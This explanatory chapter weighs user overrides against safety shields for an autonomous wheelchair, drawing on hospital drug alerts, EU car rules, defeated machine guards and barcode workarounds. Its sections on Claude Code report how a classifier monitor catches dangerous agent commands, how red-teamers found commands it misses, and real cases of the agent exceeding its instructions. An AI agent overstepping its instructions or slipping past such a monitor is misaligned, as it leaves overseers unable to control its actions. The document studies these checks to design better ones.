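The autonomy argument compares the wheelchair user with someone who can walk, who hurries down the short corridor without asking permission and accepts a small chance of bumping into a door. The wheelchair user wants to do the same, but faces a stricter standard under the shield only because they need a chair. Disability advocates use the term "dignity of risk" for the idea that people lose something important when others remove every hazard from their lives. The user also knows, unlike the designer, how much being late would matter.

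A defender of the block can reply that a choice deserves this respect only if the person understands it and makes it freely. Few people can judge a 1-in-250 risk from experience, and a care worker who is running late may push for the short route for their own benefit. These problems justify stating the risk in plain numbers and giving the button to the person in the chair, but not a ban, because people who walk also misjudge small risks and nobody closes the corridor to them.

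The third-party argument is harder to answer. The user can waive their own protection but not that of other people in the corridor, who share the risk without benefiting and can't tell that the chair is running on an override.

The best reply is that everyone who moves through a shared building puts others at some risk. If the user may never add to bystanders' risk, the middle route probably has to close too, since some of its 0.0008 risk will involve people. A block can also endanger bystanders, for example by leaving the chair in a fire exit. These are good arguments against banning all overrides, but not against limiting the risk they add. The obvious limit is the level of risk that the building already accepts from trolleys and people in a hurry, and it shouldn't be set by the user.

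### A bounded right: six short trips in a hundred

A designer can combine the two arguments by letting the user decide when to take a risk while fixing how much risk they can take in total. The earlier budget of 0.1 expected collisions over 100 trips can serve as the limit. If the chair takes the middle route by default and the user overrides the block on $k$ trips, then

$$0.0008(100-k)+0.004k=0.08+0.0032k\le 0.1\quad\Rightarrow\quad k\le 6.25,$$

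so the user can have six short trips. All six together carry a 2.4% chance of at least one collision, against 0.5% for six trips on the middle route.

The gain is 18 points per 100 trips under the learned utilities. This probably understates the gain, because the utilities are averages and the user can save the short trips for the days when time matters most.

The allowance is sensitive to the estimates, because the middle route already uses 80% of the budget:

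| Assumption | Short trips allowed per 100 |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 6 |
| Middle route's risk is 0.0009 | 3 |
| Middle route's risk is 0.001 | 0 |
| Short route's risk is 0.008 | 2 |
| Default is the long route, with no risk | 25 |

If the risks are given as intervals, the designer should calculate with the upper ends, because an allowance of six based on best guesses could easily be too high.

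Based on the last row, the user could earn extra short trips by taking the long route. Each trip on the long route instead of the middle one frees 0.0008, so four of them make room for one extra short trip. Six short trips leave 0.0008 unused, so the seventh requires only three long ones. Seven short, three long and 90 middle trips total exactly 0.1.

A user can exceed the limit if the allowance resets after every hundredth trip. They can take six short trips at the end of one block and six at the start of the next. Those 12 fall within 100 consecutive trips, over which the expected number of collisions is 0.118. The software should count over the last 100 trips instead.

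The risk of 0.004 is an average over all hours, but users will override when they are late, which may be when the corridor is busiest. If the risk at those times is 0.008, six short trips bring the total to 0.123. The software should use the risk for the hour in question and count a trip at a busy hour as more than one.

Risk to bystanders needs a separate limit. In the invented breakdown above, 0.001 of the short route's risk falls on other people. Suppose the middle route's share is 0.0001. If expected collisions with people may not exceed 0.015 over 100 trips, then $0.01+0.0009k\le0.015$, and the user gets five short trips rather than six. The stricter of the two limits applies.

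Overrides also give the program real ratings of the short route, which it otherwise lacks. They provide much less evidence about the route's risk. With overrides on six of every hundred trips and four trips a day, collecting the 3,000 collision-free trips that would justify unblocking the route would take about 34 years.

### Hard and soft stops in hospitals

Hospital software for ordering drugs provides evidence from outside machine learning on the effects of making overrides harder. It can issue a soft stop, which is only a warning, or a hard stop, which prevents the order. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) attribute the modest results of ordinary alerts to clinicians seldom responding to them.

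In another randomised trial, published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a "nearly hard stop" on prescribing the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together with warfarin, which prevents blood clots. Patients who take both are much more likely to suffer bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed it.

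The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. An alert counted as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | Nearly hard stop | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| No reorder within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The effect was large, but the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed immediately, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because the alert seemed so clearly better that withholding it from the other group would be unethical.

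Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

At the existing practice's success rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have succeeded instead of 111. The stronger block therefore stopped about 85 more orders and delayed four treatments, or one delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. The main measure was orders, not bleeding, so it doesn't show whether stopping those orders justified the delays.

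The nearly hard stop did have an override, and clinicians reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 alerts. Some surely had good reasons. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year received both drugs at its two hospitals, and the combination was warranted for some, such as certain HIV patients. But an override can still come too late for the person who needs it. If a wheelchair user has to phone someone for an override, they can wait for an answer when they are going to the kitchen, but when the chair has stopped in the road, the same procedure amounts to a hard stop.

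In HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*, Strom advised using hard alerts "extremely judiciously". His example was prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. That fits the criteria above, because the harm is permanent and falls partly on someone who can't consent. For warfarin and the antibiotic, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber, which involves a second informed person before a block is overridden.

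### What drivers may override

European law has settled similar questions for cars in some detail. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), in the version that applies from August 2026, sets these rules for cars and vans:

| System | Can the driver override it while driving? | Can the driver switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent speed assistance, which tells the driver about speeding | Yes, the driver can always go faster | Yes |
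| Advanced emergency braking | Yes | Only by a sequence of actions |
| Emergency lane-keeping | Yes | Only by a sequence of actions |
| Event data recorder, which stores data around a crash | Nothing to override | No |

Drivers can switch off braking and lane-keeping only one at a time. They can easily silence the audible warnings, but the rest of the system must keep working. All three assistance systems come back on whenever the driver starts the vehicle. The version the European Union adopted in 2019 has matching rules for emergency braking, lane warnings and pedestrian detection in buses and trucks.

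The original text of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), a technical standard for emergency braking, makes it easier for a driver to interrupt the braking than to switch the system off. The driver can interrupt the braking at any time with a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor, which a driver might do anyway in an emergency. Switching the system off takes at least two deliberate actions and isn't possible above 10 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 6 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) would also require two deliberate actions when a driver disables emergency braking through the stability control.

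A wheelchair designer could copy this arrangement. Pushing the joystick hard would briefly override one correction. Switching off the shield would take several steps and require the chair to be stationary, and the shield would come back on at the next start.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) adds that switching speed assistance back on must take no more actions than switching it off. A light stays on while the system is fully off. Manufacturers must also report the share of time or distance driven with the system on and off, and how often drivers keep to the displayed speed limit or override the system. National authorities pass the combined figures to the Commission at least every six months for two years from July 2024. This lets a regulator see how people use the right without recording each time a particular driver speeds.

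These rules partly support both sides of the argument about bystanders. The Brussels Times' *EU imposes sweeping car safety upgrades, eyes zero road deaths by 2050* (2026) reports that emergency braking in all new cars and vans has had to detect pedestrians and cyclists since 7 July 2026. The driver can override it even though it protects other people. One likely reason is that the system makes mistakes, and according to the United Nations text, it can't perform as required in all conditions. But a driver who overrides the brakes is awake, at the controls and answerable for what happens. A passenger in a self-driving wheelchair may be none of these, so the rules for cars don't automatically justify giving the passenger the same right. The rules also don't legally apply to the wheelchair, since they cover motor vehicles and their trailers.

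The crash recorder is the only system in the table that the driver can't override. The same arrangement suits a wheelchair. The user may get many overrides, but none should stop the log, because without it nobody can tell whether the six-trip limit held or what the shield had predicted.

### Whether people think before they confirm

An override after confirmation assumes that the user stops to consider the risk. Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs code on a person's computer), give reason to doubt this. Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The high rate is partly to be expected, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But when Claude Code presented whole plans, users rejected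 39% of them.

The company now has a classifier review each action by default for many users. To compare the classifier with human reviewers, it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and approving the request never ran anything dangerous. The classifier judged the same commands.

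| Reviewer | Dangerous commands caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |
| At least one of the two | 943 of 1,053 | 89.6% |

The last row follows from Anthropic's finding that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier let through. Testers also caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue.

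These data come from the developer, which was promoting the product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught 100%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for these problems to explain entirely, but the exact figures may not carry over to other settings.

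Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Unlike a shield computed from a model of the environment, the classifier offers no formal guarantee. Its 89% success rate was measured on one set of commands, and an attacker can look for others that it misses. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, its miss rate was 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic states that the classifier doesn't eliminate risk and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

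The product combines several of the rights described above. Users can tighten the system by adding rules that nobody may override. For many blocked actions, the agent can ask the user to approve an exception. For others, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, the agent can't ask, and the user has to leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to asking for manual approval. It then relies on human reviewers, who did worse in the study, when something may be going wrong. Manual approval may still work better here than the study suggests, because a request that follows three blocks is unusual and the user has a reason to read it.

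The wheelchair should take the middle route without asking, and ask for confirmation only if the user requests the short one. The learned scores predict that the user would choose the short route on about 95 trips in 100. If the chair asked "Override the block?" on each of those trips, the user would soon get into the habit of pressing yes. The confirmation request should include the numbers relevant to the choice: "The short route has five times the collision risk of the middle route. You have two short trips left."

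## Preventing users from working around the shield

A user who has no overrides left can still take the short route by switching the shield off, driving in a mode without one, or having someone push the chair. These are workarounds, or unsanctioned ways to get a result the shield blocks. If a stricter shield leads enough people to use them, it could result in more collisions than a looser one.

### The break-even point

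Suppose a designer is choosing between two shields for the wheelchair. The strict one has a threshold of zero and forces everyone onto the long route. The permissive one has the usual threshold of 0.001 and allows the middle route. Some users disable the shield and take the short route. Let $w$ be the share who disable the strict shield and $v$ the share who disable the permissive one. The average collision risk per trip is then

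$$\text{strict: }0.004w\qquad\qquad\text{permissive: }0.0008(1-v)+0.004v.$$

The strict shield does worse when

$$w>0.2+0.8v.$$

If nobody disables the permissive shield, the break-even point is 20%. If 5% of users disable it, the break-even point is 24%.

| Share who disable the shield | Collisions per 10,000 trips, strict | Collisions per 10,000 trips, permissive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 8 |
| 5% | 2 | 9.6 |
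| 10% | 4 | 11.2 |
| 20% | 8 | 14.4 |
| 30% | 12 | 17.6 |

The strict shield does better in every row, so the argument for the permissive one depends entirely on people disabling the strict one more often. If 30% disable the strict shield, all 12 collisions happen with it off, so a designer whose report covers only shielded trips will see no collisions and could miss the problem.

The 20% figure is the middle route's risk divided by the risk of an unprotected trip. If the agent trained behind a shield and drives badly without one, the risk of an unprotected trip might be 0.008, which lowers the break-even point (with $v=0$) to 10%. If most people who disable the shield then steer carefully by hand, the risk might be 0.002, which raises the break-even point to 40%.

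The model treats every collision as equally bad, whether it hurts the user or a bystander. It also assumes a single kind of unprotected use. One user might switch the shield off for a single corridor, while another leaves it off for weeks, including near the staircase. A third might ask a care worker to push the chair, which could be safer than either of these. If several people share the chair, the next user may not know that the shield is off.

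People who disable the shield may also travel more than others, so $w$ should be a share of trips rather than of users. The model leaves out the 3 points of utility per trip that people lose by complying with the strict shield. A designer might reject the strict shield for that reason even if nobody disabled it.

### Defeated guards on machines

Factories have a similar problem. To get a job done, workers sometimes disable safeguards such as a door that stops a machine when opened or a light barrier that stops it when someone reaches in.

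For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 safety experts in Germany and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, the experts estimated that people had tampered with the safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or temporarily. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) adds that the problem affected both recent and obsolete machines.

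The insurers ran a new survey between 2020 and 2022, with 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%. Permanently defeated safeguards are especially dangerous because they also endanger people who don't know the safeguard is off.

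The fall from 37% to 27.2% fits the impression of most respondents (57.3%) that the practice had become rarer over the past decade. But the two surveys had different respondents, and both figures are based largely on estimates. The insurers recruited respondents for the newer survey through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, which may have attracted people with a particular interest in the subject.

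The survey offers some support for the idea that workers bypass safeguards that get in their way. Of the respondents, 45.4% reported that workers frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors. Only 14.9% reported this for light barriers and similar devices, which DGUV notes generally hinder work less. The tasks respondents named most often were clearing faults (63.3%), setting up the machine (52.1%) and repairing it (51.1%). Workers doing these jobs often need to see the machine move, and a closed guard can make that impossible.

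Management seems to matter too. In companies where a manager had known about a defeated safeguard, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% in other companies. Defeated safeguards had caused accidents in 36.8% of the first group and 17.9% of the second. Part of this difference comes from the question itself, though, because companies with no defeated safeguards can only fall in the second group.

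EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 work injuries a year in Germany from tampering with safeguards. To test the break-even argument, researchers would also need to know how many injuries the same machines would cause with less obstructive guards, which the survey didn't cover.

### Barcode checks in hospitals

Nurses in many hospitals scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine before giving a dose. If the scans don't match the prescription, the software raises an alert. The software is more like a shield than a machine guard is, because it checks individual actions.

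In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals from 2003 to 2006. They observed and interviewed nurses, attended staff meetings, took part in a formal analysis of possible failures and examined a month of logs from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround in three groups: skipping a step, doing steps out of order, and adding an unauthorised step, such as scanning a substitute for the patient's wristband. They also listed 31 probable causes, including flat batteries, smudged barcodes and computer carts that didn't fit into patients' rooms.

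The logs covered 307,698 doses. Nurses overrode the medicine check for 10.3% of doses and the patient check in 4.2% of cases. Most of these overrides were allowed, because the software let nurses continue if they gave a reason. The figures therefore don't measure workarounds such as scanning a substitute wristband, which leaves the same record as scanning the patient.

Of the 31,772 medicine overrides that the researchers could classify, 24,620 (77%) were for unspecified scanning failures. Many were probably false blocks, in which the equipment held up a correct dose. The checks were also useful, since 23,828 alerts over one year apparently led nurses to switch to a different medicine or patient instead of overriding.

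Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) came closer by measuring medication errors in a Dutch study, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*. They observed 5,793 doses given to 1,230 patients. Nurses used a workaround for 66% of the doses, and the odds of an error were about three times as high for those doses as for the rest (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78).

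The workarounds may not have caused all of these extra errors, because a rushed nurse is more likely both to skip a scan and to make a mistake. A later analysis of the same doses, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, found workarounds in 62.7% of them, with odds 3.6 times as high between 6 and 10 p.m. as in the morning. Also, 78% of the errors were omitted doses, and only 14% were wrong doses or unordered drugs, which a scan is better suited to catching.

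Use of a safeguard can also decline over time. *Barcode medication administration system use and safety implications* (2025) analysed 613,868 doses on five wards of a London hospital trust in the system's first 16 months. The share of medicines that nurses scanned ranged from 5.6% to 67% by ward. It fell on four of the five wards, including the busiest, where it went from around 25% to around 5%. Part of the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which may have made scanning harder.

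In Grailey, Brazier and Franklin (2024), *Raising the barcode*, feedback to nurses on five wards increased medicine scanning for six weeks, after which it levelled off. On one of these wards, scanning rose from under 20% to over 55%. A senior nurse there had started a campaign that recognised the staff who scanned most, and senior nurses discussed the system's problems with the team and tried to solve them. The study can't separate the effects of the recognition, the attempts to solve problems and the attention staff received.

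Better equipment may not be enough. PSNet, a patient-safety website, summarises interviews in which nurses described the same barriers on wards with high and low equipment use, which suggests that team culture and accountability also matter. A wheelchair designer has less influence over these, but care staff who routinely switch the shield off will teach the user to do the same.

### When programmers turned off the permission prompts

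Anthropic loosened a safety check in Claude Code partly because some users were avoiding it altogether. In its March 2026 account of approval fatigue, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's permission requests.

To avoid the permission prompts, users could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability. They could also use a setting that turned off every prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against using this setting outside isolated environments and acknowledges that some developers choose it. Neither account gives the share who do, so the equivalent of $w$ is unknown.

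Anthropic then built an intermediate mode around the classifier described in the previous section. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks it. Anthropic tested both stages on harmless actions from its own employees' work, real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, and artificial attempts to leak data.

| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 cases) | Excessive actions missed (52 cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 cases) |
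|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false blocks from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, but it let through more of the dangerous ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how users would react to the stricter version. If a share $w$ of users responded to the first stage's false blocks by turning off every check, and nobody turned off the two-stage version, the stricter version would miss more excessive actions when

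$$0.066(1-w)+w>0.17,$$

or when $w$ exceeds about 11%. This is an illustration based on Anthropic's error rates, and it assumes that all users face the same number of excessive actions. The estimate is also imprecise, because a miss rate of 17% in 52 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic recommends the new mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip permissions, and concedes that it is arguably worse for someone who carefully reviews every action. In the August 2026 comparison, though, few human reviewers were that careful.

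The company also found that many users had set up rules approving whole classes of commands in advance, which would have kept the most dangerous commands from reaching the classifier. The new mode therefore suspends rules known to allow arbitrary code to run. A wheelchair designer should similarly check whether a convenience setting, such as a saved route, lets the chair move without a check by the shield.

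None of the reinforcement-learning studies described measured how often people work around a shield, and there may be no such study yet. Studies in factories and Dutch hospitals found rates above 20%, so a $w$ of that size is plausible, but they measured those rates across machines and doses, not wheelchair trips. Those studies also didn't compare total harm under a strict and a permissive safeguard. The arithmetic shows that a stricter shield can increase total harm, but it is unknown whether one has done so in practice.

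### Removing the motive first

ISO 14119 is an international standard for interlocks, the devices that keep a machine from running while a guard is open. The final draft of the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action that disables or bypasses an interlock, so that someone uses the machine in an unintended way or without the necessary protection. The action is done by hand or with readily available objects, such as a screwdriver, a coin or adhesive tape.

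Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, a supplier's guide to the previous edition, explains that designers must minimise the motivation for defeating an interlock and describes a four-step process for doing so. In outline, the process is:

1. Build and install the interlock according to the basic requirements.
2. Check whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat it.
3. Change the design or add a suitable operating mode to remove that reason.
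4. If a motive remains, add measures that make defeat harder.

The equipment maker SICK lists an annex for evaluating the motive for defeating safeguards among the main changes in the 2013 edition. The third step often involves tasks that are difficult in a machine's normal mode. KANBrief traces many defeated safeguards to machines that can't be set up or checked for faults safely. A mode that runs the machine slowly while a technician watches can remove the reason for disabling the guard.

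A wheelchair designer can do the same by listing the user's tasks and asking what the user would gain on each by switching off the shield. The examples in this table are invented.

| Task | With the shield on | Gain from switching it off | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting to lunch when late | The chair takes a slower route | A few minutes | Find a quicker safe route |
| Pulling up to a table | The chair stops half a metre away | The user can reach the food | Add a very slow mode that permits gentle contact |
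| Passing a doorway whose door is gone | The chair takes a detour | A shorter trip | Correct the model |

The table is probably the most urgent of the three. A user who can't eat without disabling the shield will disable it several times a day, and may stop switching it back on.

### What to log

To find out whether people are working around the shield, the designer needs records from every mode, including those without a shield.

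| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks per user and situation | Places where the shield obstructs someone most | Fewer blocks may mean that the user has switched the shield off |
| Repeated attempts at a blocked action | A pressing need or a false block | The agent may be retrying without the user's knowledge |
| Time and distance in unshielded modes | The share of unprotected use | It may leave out trips on which someone pushes the chair |
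| Collisions and near misses in all modes | Total harm | Serious events are too rare for quick comparisons |

The records are most useful together. Suppose the shield blocks a user 60 times in January and 10 times in March. The user may have come to accept the middle route, or someone may have fixed a false block. But if the distance driven without the shield rose over the same period, it is more likely that the user is working around the shield.

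The program can use the third record to estimate $w$, but it needs many trips. If 12 of 100 trips were unshielded, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly 7% to 20%, which reaches the break-even point. The uncertainty is greater if most of those trips came from one or two people, because their choices aren't independent.

Asking people to pick a reason for each workaround is less reliable. In the London study, nurses' most common stated reason for not scanning a medicine became "barcode unreadable", the first option on the menu, although observers had seen nurses bypass the prompt without trying to scan. If the wheelchair offers a similar menu, an assessor should compare the answers with the shield's trace and ask the user about a few specific trips.

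A detailed log also records when someone leaves the bedroom, visits a neighbour or goes to the toilet. If users think staff will use the log against them, they may find workarounds that leave no record. The designer can reduce this risk by giving managers only totals, keeping detailed records for a short period and letting users see those records.

### How to respond

The responses should start with those that make the shield less annoying without permitting more risk.

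1. **Remove false blocks.** The assessor should look at the situations with the most blocks and correct the model or specification where the diagnosis finds an error. Each correction removes a reason to disable the shield and leaves the safety threshold unchanged.

2. **Offer a better safe alternative.** If the chair has been replacing the short route with the long one, switching to the middle route halves the loss of utility from 6 points to 3. Sometimes the best alternative has nothing to do with steering. If the user mainly wants to be on time for lunch, a reminder five minutes earlier could make the middle route good enough.

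3. **Explain the block.** An explanation can help a user who thinks the chair is malfunctioning. It comes after the first two steps because it can't make a bad alternative acceptable, and participants in the Naples study disliked a robot that explained itself but ignored their preferences.

4. **Allow a bounded override.** The earlier allowance of six short trips in 100 adds $6\times0.0032=0.0192$ expected collisions per user. A user who disables the shield and takes the short route every time adds $100\times0.0032=0.32$. The allowance therefore reduces total risk if it persuades more than 6% of all users to keep the shield on when they would otherwise have disabled it. This assumes that everyone uses the full allowance, so the true break-even point may be lower.

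5. **Make disabling harder.** The designer can require several deliberate steps or a second person. This comes last because it also obstructs people with a good reason, as the delayed treatments in the hospital trial showed, and it may push others towards workarounds that are harder to detect.

The German safety specialists favoured a similar mix. When asked what helps most to prevent people from defeating safeguards, 72.4% chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that distinguish people from machinery or controls that detect a defeated guard. A clear commitment by management came next, at 66.9%, and 48.8% wanted tougher action after incidents. The survey collected opinions and didn't test any of the measures. Koppel and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from their hospital observations: with rare exceptions, following the procedure should be easier than working around it.

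### When bystanders bear the risk

Under the break-even argument, users' willingness to disable the shield is a reason to permit more risk. That may be sensible when the user is the one who gets hurt, but it is much harder to justify when a bystander does. If the designer loosens the shield whenever enough users disable it, the people most willing to break the rules end up deciding how much danger everyone else faces.

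A designer can also reduce the share $w$ by making the shield harder to disable. Protecting other people is a stronger reason to do this than protecting users from their own choices. When bystanders could be severely harmed, the designer should add a lock without trying the first four responses beforehand.

But a strict shield without a lock may protect bystanders less well than a permissive one. In the invented breakdown from the previous section, the short route's risk to other people is 0.001 per trip and the middle route's is 0.0001. Counting only those collisions, the strict shield does worse when

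$$0.001w>0.0001(1-v)+0.001v,$$

or $w>0.1+0.9v$. If nobody disables the permissive shield, the break-even point is 10%, half the figure for all collisions. A designer who chooses strictness for the sake of bystanders therefore has to keep workarounds especially rare.

One way to keep users from working around the shield is to separate the rules that protect other people from those that protect only the user. A powered wheelchair could keep a locked speed limit near pedestrians while letting the user relax the limits on jolts and contact with furniture. If a single switch controlled all of these limits, a user who only wanted to pull up to a table would also have to turn off the protection for people in the corridor. The lock still needs an emergency release for an attendant, in case the chair stops in a fire exit.
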